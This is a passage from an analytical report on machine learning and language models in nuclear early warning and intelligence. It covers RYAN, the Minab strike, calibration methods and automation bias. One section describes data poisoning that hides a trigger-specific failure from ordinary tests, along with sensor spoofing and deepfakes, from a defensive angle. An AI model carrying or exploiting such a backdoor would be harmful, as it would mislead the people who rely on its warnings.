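Accounts of the computing also differ. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer and one of Schaefer's co-authors, sees no sign in the East German files that the KGB gave its indicators numerical weights. The files also mention problems with software and algorithms that were apparently still unsolved. This account seems to contradict the description of 40,000 weighted elements. The most likely explanation is that the model of relative power and the catalogue of indicators were separate parts of RYAN, but the evidence is inconclusive.

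American intelligence agencies changed their minds about the model's influence. In a 1987 estimate, they concluded that the top Soviet leaders, on the whole, had not seen a surprise attack in peacetime as a serious prospect. In a 1988 estimate, they accepted that the model's results might have added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters. The Advisory Board, which reports both estimates, believed that the fear was real but was unsure how much the model drove the Politburo's thinking. It thought a model presented as scientific might have appealed to the leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

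Other evidence suggests that the leaders had doubts about RYAN's premise. Andropov told the head of the Stasi in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but not willing to start one, though he added that he might be wrong. In 1983, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told the Politburo he thought the Americans would not dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason. The last head of the KGB later dismissed RYAN as window dressing.

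Soviet leaders were already afraid before the collection effort began, so RYAN probably reinforced their fear more than it created it. In 1984, a KGB deputy director told Markus Wolf, the East German foreign intelligence chief, that the indicators needed revision and that false ones could deceive them. Wolf wanted constant checks on whether events amounted to a crisis. Monthly RYAN reports nevertheless continued until April 1989, although relations with Washington had greatly improved by then.

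### How a learned system could repeat the pattern

RYAN's specialists chose the weights themselves. A machine-learning model would derive them from data, but the bias would remain if the data came from an organisation like the KGB.

Strategic warning has few labels that are certain to be correct, so developers might use analysts' past judgements instead. The model would then learn to predict the analysts' conclusions, including their mistakes. If they had rated every large exercise as threatening during one tense decade, the model would do the same, and would still score well when tested against their other judgements.

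A model may also count one piece of information several times. Suppose the odds are 100 to 1 against an attack being in preparation, and a certain kind of report is three times as likely when an attack is being prepared as when it is not. Five independent reports multiply the odds of an attack being in preparation by 243, which raises the probability to about 71 per cent. If all five repeat one agent's claim, they should count as one report, which multiplies the odds by 3 and raises the probability to only about 3 per cent. Copies can be hard to recognise because each agency may reword the claim and hide the name of its source. The KGB depended heavily on East German intelligence for RYAN, so some of its apparent confirmations may have come from the same agents, though there is no public count of how often this happened.

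The third problem arises when an agency stores a model's outputs alongside its raw intelligence. A model might label a movement of launchers "probable attack preparations". An analyst repeats the phrase in a report, the report enters the archive, and developers use the archive to train the next version, which learns the earlier model's output as fact. This is the same loop as in the formula above, but it could repeat much faster than it did with RYAN's monthly reports.

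Keeping a model's outputs out of its training data would prevent the most direct form of the feedback loop. Their indirect influence would be harder to exclude, since analysts who read the outputs every day may begin to interpret events in line with them. Officials might also order more surveillance wherever the outputs indicated a threat, which would find more suspicious activity even if the adversary had done nothing new.

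### Language models that summarise intelligence

Language models could spread such errors because they can turn thousands of reports into short, fluent summaries. They may invent a detail, leave out an important one or drop a qualification. The telegrams that Gordievsky described listed a coming attack as one of several possible explanations for an alert. A summary that mentioned only that explanation would present a possibility as a warning, even if it contained no invented facts.

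There appear to be no public error rates for language models working on secret intelligence, so the closest evidence comes from news and science. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists assess about 3,000 answers from widely used AI assistants to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers and major accuracy problems, including outdated information, in 20 per cent. These assistants had to find their own sources, which is harder than summarising a report supplied by an analyst.

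In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared summaries of scientific papers with the papers themselves. Language models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to state a conclusion too broadly. For some models, this happened in 26 to 73 per cent of summaries. This is a bias rather than random error, because the summaries tended to drop limits and qualifications rather than add them. Taking the majority view of several similar models would therefore not necessarily correct it.

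Both studies tested models that newer ones have since replaced, so their percentages are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. But even a low error rate would matter in a large archive. If 2 per cent of summaries contained a serious error and an assessment used 100 of them, the chance that at least one was wrong would be about 87 per cent. Repeated summarising can also remove qualifications. If each of three successive summaries had a 10 per cent chance of dropping the word "possibly", the final version would lack it about 27 per cent of the time.

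A model could also help find errors, for instance by comparing a summary with the original report and marking every claim the report does not support. This would catch many invented claims and missing qualifications, but not false claims in the report itself.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. This was conventional targeting, so it bears on nuclear early warning only by analogy, but it shows how an old database entry can go uncorrected through several stages of review.

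The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. According to Just Security, between 2013 and 2016 a fence was built between the two, the watchtowers were removed and a sports field was added. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the target data, still labelled the building as part of the base in 2026. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible, and that officers had used this outdated information to set the target coordinates.

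*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports further details from unnamed officials. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff later fed the site, with its old label, into Maven, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data. The site became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

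Several reports agree on the outdated label, but AI's role is much less certain. The Decoder relays earlier reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, working within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Nobody has publicly shown that Claude or any other model selected the school, raised its priority or independently judged it to be a military building. According to NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*, former CIA director David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the decision with help from AI, but he offered no new evidence.

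The officials in the Los Angeles Times account make the narrower claim that some staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Another account suggests that warnings did exist. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources said the targeting platform contained such alerts. Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in a different part of the system or were too general to single out the school. Only the full investigation, which the Pentagon has not released, could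 settle this.

Agahi uses Minab to show the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. The case is good evidence that people failed to check, but not yet that an AI assessment was faulty. The false label was already years old when it entered Maven, and a human planner with a paper list could have made the same mistake. The software may have contributed by speeding up the work. Target lists that used to take hours to work on took several minutes, while the military had cut the Central Command team responsible for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one. That team did not review the site, though it is uncertain whether a review would have found the error.

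Attack assessment also depends on records of what is at each location. If a database lists a disused missile base as active, a model could mistake a space rocket launched nearby for a missile, or misidentify an incoming missile's target.

### Poisoned data, false signals and fabricated media

The Americans were wrong about Minab without anyone deceiving them. A deliberate falsehood is harder to detect than such a mistake because its author can design it to pass the usual checks.

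Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data. It may lower a model's overall accuracy, which ordinary tests are likely to reveal. A more dangerous kind leaves the model working normally except in one situation that matters to the adversary, such as the launch of a particular missile. If the tests do not include that situation, the model will pass them. A classified archive of satellite recordings is difficult for outsiders to alter. Strategic warning is more exposed because it also uses public images, news and commercial data, which many people can change. A government can also cause errors in a foreign model without altering its data, by controlling what the other country's sensors record in peacetime.

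Spoofing means giving a sensor or a communications link false signals that look real. Dual phenomenology, which requires two different types of sensor to agree, offers some protection because an adversary would have to deceive both consistently. But its strength depends on the sensors' errors being independent, and a deliberate attempt to deceive both would make them err together. If such an attempt were as likely as a real attack in any given ten minutes, the chance of a real attack would be only about 50 per cent even when both sensors raised an alarm.

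Faking an attack may be less likely, because a state that convinced a nuclear-armed enemy it was under attack would risk retaliation. A third party that wanted two other countries to fight would have a stronger motive. An attacker might also cause repeated false alarms so that operators stopped believing them, or hide a real launch.

Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist, argues in Foreign Affairs that deepfakes (realistic images, video or sound made with AI) could help convince a leader that a nuclear attack was coming or had already begun. A fake video of a president ordering an attack would not produce a radar track, so it could not by itself pass the checks on a missile warning. Its main danger is that it could change how leaders interpret an ambiguous alarm. In the earlier example, a crisis raised the chance that a single sensor's alarm was real from 0.2 to 16 per cent. A deepfake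 that persuaded leaders they were in such a crisis could lead them to use the higher figure when the lower one was correct.

That makes Dumbacher's concern plausible even if nobody would launch missiles because of a video alone. Governments can check a video through private channels and their own intelligence, and would probably expose most fakes within hours, but a missile warning might allow only minutes. Because deepfakes exist, leaders could also dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

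### Cross-checking and provenance

Data provenance, the record of where data came from and what was done to them, would help with many of the errors above. A record of sources could show that five reports came from one agent, and marking machine-written summaries could keep them out of the next training set. Recording when each label was last checked could have shown that nobody had checked the Minab label for years. DIU already asks vendors to supply such records for its proposed threat-analysis software.

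A claim can be false even when its provenance is fully documented. If the enemy deceives an agent, the agent's report will be genuine and its provenance record perfect, but its content will be wrong. Secrecy also limits what the record can contain, because agencies protect their sources even from one another. The record is also useful only if somebody acts on it. If CNN's sources are right about Minab, the system contained the warnings and officials skipped them to save time.

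Cross-checking compares a claim with evidence of a different origin. Recent satellite pictures would have contradicted the label on the school, as the analyst's 2019 note already did. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work quoted in the Los Angeles Times. The person said the function had already caught some anomalies, but there are no public figures for how many errors it finds or misses. It can compare only the information it receives, so it would still miss a note in an unconnected system.

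Connecting more systems would bring in more such notes, but would also let a single false entry spread to more places. Keeping some evidence separate from the model, as Hays recommends for sensors, would limit the spread. Comparing that evidence with the model's output takes time, which is available for most strategic warning but not after a launch. Old records and training labels therefore have to be checked long before an alarm, so that only live sensors are left to compare in the final minutes.

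Checking the inputs will not settle every question about an adversary's intentions. In 1984, American analysts concluded with great confidence that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of war and that their warnings were propaganda. The Advisory Board thought this was the wrong way to report such thin evidence. It proposed that analysts list the main explanations and rate each by how likely it was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. The analysts might reasonably have rated propaganda the more likely explanation, but wrongly rejecting a real Soviet fear of attack could have led Washington to hold exercises that made war more likely. A language model could draft such a list, but it might omit the correct explanation if all its sources had made the same mistake.

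## What a confidence score tells an operator

Even a model with sound inputs makes mistakes, and its confidence score gives the operator a first indication of how likely a mistake is. The operator can safely read a score of 0.99 for "missile" as a 99 per cent chance only if somebody has compared the model's scores with real outcomes under conditions like those at the time of the alert. DIU has asked vendors for confidence-scored alerts, but its public request does not define the score.

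### Randomness and lack of knowledge

Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, and epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) illustrates both with a detector's false alarms. Suppose engineers know that a detector gives one false alarm every two years on average. They still cannot say whether one will come tonight, and that uncertainty is aleatory. If the detector is new, they may not know whether it gives one false alarm every two years or ten a year. That uncertainty is epistemic, and more testing can reduce it.

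The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. More study of a well-understood detector will not predict which night it will fail, so the remedy is a more reliable detector or an independent one. If the false-alarm rate is unknown, the remedy is to gather more evidence, if there is time. The National Academies add that new evidence can increase uncertainty by revealing a source of error that nobody had considered.

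A single confidence score combines two kinds of uncertainty, and the operator cannot tell them apart. A model may give a track a score of 0.5 because its training data contained many similar tracks, half of which were missiles, or because the data contained nothing similar.

### How a classifier produces a score

A neural network that sorts tracks into "missile" and "false track" first computes a raw number for each category. A formula called softmax then turns the raw numbers, z, into scores, s:

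$$s_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the raw numbers are 4.6 for "missile" and 0 for "false track", the scores are 0.99 and 0.01. Like probabilities, the scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, but the formula guarantees this for any raw numbers, even those of an untrained network.

Training rewards scores that agree with the labels, which often brings the scores close to real frequencies. It can also make them too high. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, training can still reduce the error by making the raw numbers larger. The scores then move towards 1 even if the network's accuracy on new tracks doesn't improve.

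A large language model can also state its confidence in words, for instance by writing "90 per cent" after an answer. The model generates that number as text, like the rest of the answer. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) caution that the number may partly reflect how the question was phrased.

### Checking scores against outcomes

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence, 80 per cent should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps:

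$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here B is the number of bins, n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc_b is the share of answers in bin b that are correct, and conf_b is their average confidence. The following table shows the calculation for 100 invented alerts.

| Confidence | Alerts | Average confidence | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of alerts |
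|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.65 | 20 | 0.55 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.65 to 0.85 | 30 | 0.75 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.85 to 1.00 | 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.10. Most of it comes from the most confident alerts. Ten of these were wrong, compared with the two or three expected from their scores.

The result depends on the choice of bins. If the testers merged the two lower bins, the underconfidence in one would cancel most of the overconfidence in the other, and the ECE would fall to 0.08 without any change in the model.

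A useless model can also have a perfect ECE. Take the model that labels every track false and so misses every missile. It is right 99.92 per cent of the time, and if it states that figure as its confidence, its ECE is zero. Many researchers prefer the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

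$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting an honest belief, and a perfect score is zero. But the useless model would score about 0.0008, which looks close to perfect. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) lists this insensitivity to rare events as one of the measure's drawbacks. A warning agency would need to report results for real missiles separately.

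### Correcting a score for the base rate

Developers often train a classifier on equal numbers of examples from each category so that it does not ignore the rare one. Its scores then apply to a world in which half of all cases belong to the rare category. Suppose a model is trained on half attacks and half non-attacks, is perfectly calibrated for that mixture, and gives a score of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. If the real chance of an attack in a ten-minute window is 1.9 × 10⁻⁸, the corrected probability of an attack is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 530,000.

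Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the correction from Bayes' theorem. For two categories it is:

$$p = \frac{\frac{\pi}{\pi_t}\,s}{\frac{\pi}{\pi_t}\,s + \frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi_t}\,(1-s)}$$

Here s is the model's score, π_t is the share of attacks in the training data and π is the real base rate. The formula replaces the training base rate with the real one. For the corrected probability to be 50 per cent, the model's score would have to be about 0.99999998. Nobody could check a score that precise, because it allows only one error in about 53 million alerts with that score.

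The correction is smaller for sorting tracks. If a model trained on equal numbers of missile and false tracks gives a score of 0.99, and live data contain 1,200 false tracks for each missile, the corrected probability is 7.6 per cent. The same correction is needed if engineers trained the model on the real archive but counted each missed missile as 1,200 errors, because that has much the same effect on the scores.

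The formula assumes that only the base rate has changed, and that missiles and false tracks each look the same in live data as in the training data. *Shift Happens* (2021) distinguishes this kind of change from a change in the inputs and from a change in how inputs relate to labels. If a missile burns for 160 seconds when the simulator assumed 180, the formula will adjust a score that was already wrong.

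When the assumption holds, the correction works well. Saerens and colleagues trained a network on two equally common classes of artificial data and tested it on data in which one class made up only 10 per cent. Correcting with the true proportion raised accuracy from 90.1 to 94.0 per cent. Their method for estimating the new proportion from unlabelled data gave 14.7 per cent instead of 10, but correcting with that estimate still raised accuracy to 93.6 per cent. A warning agency could use this method to follow changes in the proportion of false tracks, but not to estimate the base rate of attacks, because an error of a few percentage points is far larger than that rate.

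### Calibration when conditions change

There appear to be no public calibration figures for missile-warning software, so the evidence on distribution shift comes from other models and applies only by analogy. The Air Force's experimental program was mostly wrong while its confidence stayed high, but that is one case with few published details.

Ovadia and colleagues made the first large comparison of how well different methods stay calibrated on unfamiliar data in 2019. They distorted photographs in 80 ways, with blur and other effects at five strengths, and also tested text and advertising data. Calibration got worse with every method as the data moved further from the training data. One common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw numbers by a constant chosen on held-back data. Dividing by 2 would turn the score of 0.99 above into 0.91 and leave the model's choice of category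 unchanged. Temperature scaling gave good calibration on images like those used to choose the constant, but much poorer calibration on heavily distorted ones.

Some newer vision models do not fit that pattern. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several were underconfident on familiar photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2 per cent of the time but had an ECE of 0.094. Unfamiliar data tended to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly offset the underconfidence. On a newly collected set of photographs, the newer models' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 on familiar data, but it raised the ECE of EVA, another newer model, by 0.034 under the heaviest distortion. A correction that works well in routine testing can therefore make confidence scores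 less reliable when inputs are badly distorted, which is when reliability matters most.

The closest open analogue to early warning is probably a test on satellite and aerial images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained a simple final layer on each of 16 image models to classify scenes, then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the images. Average accuracy was 84 per cent on clean images, 34 per cent under moderate cloud and 15 per cent under the thickest cloud. Among models pretrained on satellite or aerial images, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from about 0.03 to 0.400 under moderate cloud, and temperature scaling left it at 0.403. Models pretrained on everyday photographs reached only 0.241. Motion blur did much less damage.

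A model's calibration on clean images also barely predicted how it would rank under cloud, so an agency that chose the best-calibrated model on clear days might not have the best one for bad conditions. The clouds were artificial, the researchers did not retrain the whole networks, and a missile plume is a very different target from a landscape, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems.

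Preparing a model for unfamiliar conditions may make its confidence scores less accurate in ordinary ones. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real changes in the data, such as a switch to different hospital scanners, and found that better calibration under shift often meant worse calibration on familiar data. A warning agency might have to accept less accurate scores on thousands of ordinary tracks to get less overconfident ones in an attack.

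### The confidence that language models state

Language models matter mostly for strategic warning. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models released in 2025 or earlier. Across six sets of questions, the models stated 88 per cent confidence on average and were right 79 per cent of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within one year, they gave themselves a 34.2 per cent chance of being right, while the chance calculated from official life tables was 9.6 per cent. On some easy tests they were underconfident.

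When ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 four-choice questions to 15 models of early 2026, the results were mixed. Someone who guessed every answer and stated 25 per cent confidence each time would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access, but five models scored worse than the guesser. On questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day, the best models appropriately stated low confidence. Stating the right confidence about an adversary's intentions is harder, because intelligence reports offer plenty of plausible but inconclusive evidence.

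Forecasting is closer to strategic warning than trivia is. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on events that took place after their training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), 0.120. It gave 20 events a probability above 90 per cent, and 14 of them happened. The other four models had ECEs of 0.284 to 0.395, but these are probably inflated, because the instructions asked for the probability of "yes" and some models seem to have given their confidence in whichever answer they chose. GPT-5.2, for example, gave a figure below 50 per cent only once.

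*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study, reports that the stated confidence of five of six leading models was either unrelated to whether they were right or higher when they were wrong. The task was narrow, but the result shows that a model's confidence can be informative on one kind of question and worthless on another. *CALIBER* (2026) reports a training method that reduced calibration error even on some unfamiliar question sets, though clear errors remained. An agency would still have to test its chosen model on the specific task, and if that task is judging intentions, it would have few known outcomes to test against.

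### Methods for estimating uncertainty

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting points. The system averages their scores and can report how much they differ. If five models all give a track 0.5, the track is probably ambiguous. If their scores range from 0.05 to 0.95, the average may still be 0.5, but the spread suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. Ensembles did best overall in Ovadia and colleagues' tests, and five models gave most of the benefit. Roschewitz and colleagues got their best results by combining ensembles with large pretrained models.

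Ensembles have no mathematical guarantee, and their members can all make the same mistake. Five classifiers trained on the simulator that gave missile A a burn time of 180 seconds would all put the threshold in the wrong place. Lehmann and colleagues found that ensembles helped only partly under cloud, but the members of their ensembles differed only in the final layer and were probably too similar.

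Bayesian methods start with a probability for each possible setting of the model, update these probabilities with the training data, and use them to weight an average of the predictions from all the settings. In the burn-time example, suppose a missile burns for 162 seconds and was equally likely beforehand to be an A or a B. B burns for 150 seconds on average, and individual flights of either type vary with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. A classifier that assumes A's average is exactly 180 seconds gives a 3 per cent chance that the missile is an A. If analysts had allowed a 30 per cent chance that A's average is really 160 seconds, the answer would be 83 per cent.

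The probabilities are guaranteed to be right on average if the initial probabilities and the form of the model are right. If the analysts had given the 160-second figure only a 1 per cent chance, the answer would be 16 per cent. Neural networks also have too many parameters for an exact calculation, so engineers use approximations. In Ovadia and colleagues' tests, one approximation did very well on handwritten digits but was hard to get working on larger problems. Lehmann and colleagues tried a Bayesian final layer, which roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

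Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a list of possible answers. Engineers set aside labelled examples that the model did not train on, say 99 tracks. For each one they compute 1 minus the score the model gave to the correct label, then sort the results. For a 90 per cent guarantee they take the 90th smallest. If that value is 0.7, the system lists every label that scores at least 0.3. A new track with 0.55 for "Russian missile", 0.35 for "Chinese missile" and 0.10 for "space rocket" would get a list containing both missile labels.

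The list will contain the correct label at least 90 per cent of the time, however poor the model is, because a poor model produces longer lists. This guarantee requires new cases to be exchangeable with the 99 set aside, which means that the order in which the cases arrived carries no information about them. A wartime salvo after years of single test launches breaks that condition. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that such a shift nullifies the guarantee of its own method for language models. The method still kept some value on unfamiliar languages, where its calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the models' raw word probabilities.

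The guarantee also holds on average across all tracks, not within each category. Missiles are so rare among the tracks that the lists could omit "missile" for every real missile and still meet the guarantee. Engineers can calibrate each category separately, but with three flights of a Hwasong-18 they can guarantee at most 75 per cent for that missile. A nuclear attack has no examples, so they could guarantee that the list includes it only by putting it on every list.

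Anomaly detection, which flags unfamiliar inputs, can use a network's internal features as well as simple measurements such as burn time. The software measures how far a new track's features lie from the nearest training examples and flags any track further away than 99 per cent of known tracks. It will then flag about 1 per cent of ordinary tracks, as long as ordinary tracks stay the same, but there is no guarantee of how many unfamiliar tracks it will catch. The classifier's confidence is a poor substitute, since most of the methods that Ovadia and colleagues trained on handwritten digits gave high scores to images that were not digits. Lehmann and colleagues consider internal features more promising. But they also found that clouds and noise changed the features of the satellite-trained models relatively little, even as accuracy collapsed, which might make those inputs hard to detect.

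### Abstention with minutes left

A model abstains when it gives no answer and refers the case to a person, usually because its confidence is low or the input is unfamiliar. If its wrong answers tend to have lower scores than its right ones, abstention makes the remaining answers more accurate. Engineers can choose the score below which the model abstains so that the remaining answers reach a set accuracy on test data, but that accuracy holds only for similar data. In the satellite-image test, withholding the least confident 10 per cent of answers helped less as conditions worsened, and eventually not at all, because many wrong answers had high scores.

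An abstention is not evidence against an attack, so the track has to stay on the screen. The operator's options depend on when the model abstains. In the earlier example of a 25-minute flight, radar confirms the missile 10 minutes after launch and the president has 6 minutes to decide. If the infrared model abstains after 3 minutes, analysts can study the raw images for 7 minutes while they wait for the radar, so the abstention causes no delay. If a model that combines infrared and radar abstains after 12 minutes, any extra analysis reduces the president's 6 minutes.

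The abstention would be more useful with a stated reason. An operator who knows the signal is too noisy can wait for the next few images. If the plume is unlike any on record, the operator might call a missile specialist instead, since waiting may achieve little. If infrared and radar disagree, the operator can ask both crews to check their equipment. When none of this resolves the track in time, the operator can report it as unresolved, and commanders can take precautions that are easy to reverse.

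The number of abstentions could also rise sharply during an attack. A model that abstained on 10 per cent of 6,500 tracks a month would refer about 22 a day to analysts, which a staffed centre could probably handle. In a salvo of 200 unfamiliar missiles, it might refer all 200 at once. Five analysts taking two minutes per track would get through 25 in ten minutes. Firm radar confirmation of a few missiles would be enough to establish that an attack was coming, but the analysts would not know how large it was, which could affect the president's choice.

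### Calibration for an event that has never happened

If a model's confidence scores are well calibrated, about nine in ten of the alerts it scores at 0.9 will be real attacks. This cannot be checked against real outcomes because there have been no nuclear missile attacks. Records from years without an attack can still show that the model seldom gives a high score when nothing is happening.

Some parts of the problem have known outcomes against which scores can be checked. Data from thousands of launches can show whether tracks scored at 0.9 are missiles nine times in ten, and where those missiles landed. A government could therefore have calibrated scores for "this is a missile" and perhaps for "it will land here", but not for "this is the start of a nuclear war".

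An expert who puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 a year is stating a degree of belief, not a frequency. The figure measures how strongly the expert expects an attack and should govern what risks they would accept. Evidence can still change it through Bayes' theorem, but very slowly in this case. If one expert says 1 in 100 a year and another says 1 in 10,000, the 66-year record without an attack favours the lower figure by less than two to one.

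One could instead judge the experts by their forecasts of missile tests or border clashes. If events that an expert gives a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time, that is a reason to take the expert seriously. It is weaker evidence for the expert's view of nuclear war, for the same reason that a model's record on familiar data is weak evidence for its answers on unfamiliar data.

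There is still a good case for using degrees of belief, because leaders have to act on some estimate and others can criticise one that is written down. The National Academies note that Bayesian probability can handle both randomness and lack of knowledge. But a belief can look like a measurement once software displays it, as the 90 per cent figure from the simulated crises would.

A display could avoid this by separating the evidence from the base rate. Instead of 0.99, it could report that the data are 99 times as likely in an attack as without one, and give the probability of an attack for several base rates. That probability would be about 1 in 53 million at a base rate of 1 attack in 100,000 years, about 1 in 53,000 at 1 in 100 years, and about 0.7 per cent in a crisis so severe that leaders put the chance of an attack that day at 1 per cent. The figure of 99 is itself partly an estimate,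 because the archive can show how often such data appear without an attack, but how often they would appear in an attack has to be estimated largely from simulations.

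## How operators and leaders misread machine warnings

A confidence score is useful only if the people who have to act receive it and understand it. Software and staff shorten a warning several times between the sensor and the president, and each time they can remove a reason for doubt. The people who receive the warning may then trust it too much or too little.

### From a bright spot to a briefing

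In this invented example, a satellite detects a bright spot near a missile field at sunrise.

| Stage | What the next program or person receives | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw signal | Twelve infrared images of a bright spot | Nothing yet |
| Track | One moving object with an estimated path | The chance that the images show separate reflections |
| Label | "Missile", with a score of 0.99 | The other explanation, sunlit cloud |
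| Confidence word | "High confidence" | The score and how the model produced it |
| Briefing | "We have detected a launch" | The confidence word, and the fact that only one sensor has reported |

The word used to express confidence may do the most damage. In the earlier example, a score of 0.99 meant a 7.6 per cent chance of a missile after correction for the base rate. A rule that labelled every score above 0.95 "high confidence" would hide that low probability. Falcone and colleagues write that the White House receives an alert when sensor data indicate a threat with "medium or high confidence", so the label could also affect whether an alert is sent. Those levels appear to have no public definition.

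Each person in this chain, however careful, shortens the message because the next has less time to read it. It reaches the president with a set of prepared strike options. Blair (2020) argues in *Loose Cannons* that American nuclear procedures push decisions towards pre-programmed plans and could "steamroll" a president into ordering a strike. A president who hears "we have detected a launch" and then a list of options has little reason to ask what the satellite measured.

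### "Launch" and "missile strike"

In 1983, sunlight caused a false alarm in the Soviet early warning system, which showed its operators an interpretation instead of a measurement. Horowitz and colleagues describe a siren and a large red screen that flashed "launch" and "missile strike". Petrov, the duty officer, recalled that the system gave the alert its highest level of confidence. The sensor had measured a flash of light. The software classified the flash as a launch, and "missile strike" implied a hostile purpose, which no infrared sensor can measure.

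Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a warning system should show what it measured, such as "flash". Operators would then be less likely to mistake an interpretation for a fact, but they would have to work out what the flash means when time is short.

The suggestion is sensible, but the 1983 case is weak evidence for it. Petrov saw the alarming words and still put the odds of a real attack at about 50-50, so the display did not mislead him in the way feared. "Flash" alone would also be a poor display for operators who deal with thousands of tracks a month. A better one might show the measurement beside the interpretation: "Bright flash in 12 images. Software classifies it as a missile. Radar cannot see this area yet." Without the last sentence, an operator could mistake a lack of radar coverage for evidence that nothing is there.

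### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead an operator to report an attack because of a false alarm, which is an error of commission, or to overlook signs of a real attack because the software has raised no alarm, which is an error of omission. Horowitz and colleagues cite flight-simulator experiments in which people using very good but imperfect automation made both kinds of error.

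People also make the opposite mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion. They reject a machine's advice even though the evidence shows that it deserves more weight. In experiments cited by Horowitz and colleagues, people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing each make mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the military example of the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By the paper's account, the crew rejected a correct identification from the ship's combat system.

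Whether trust is excessive depends on how reliable the machine is, but in early warning a machine's record is a poor guide to its reliability. Suppose a model correctly reported "no attack" in every ten-minute window for ten years, about 526,000 windows in all. A broken program that always reported "no attack" would have the same record, so the record cannot show whether the model would detect an attack.

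Falcone and colleagues argue that frequent correct reports of "no attack" persuade operators and leaders that a system is more accurate than it is, particularly when they no longer see the original data. In the debate that Breaking Defense covered, Scharre warned that such a record could lull people into no longer thinking for themselves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that offers some experimental support for this. It found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

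Alarms could have the opposite effect on the same crew. If nearly every alarm turns out to be false, operators learn to doubt alarms but still trust the system when it raises none. Doubting a single alarm is reasonable when real attacks are rare, but the doubt becomes unwarranted if the crew also dismisses a radar track that confirms the alarm.

### Experiments with aircraft pictures

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested how about 9,000 adults in nine countries used advice in a military task, deciding whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They practised on five pictures with feedback, then had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten more, in which parts of the aircraft were hidden.

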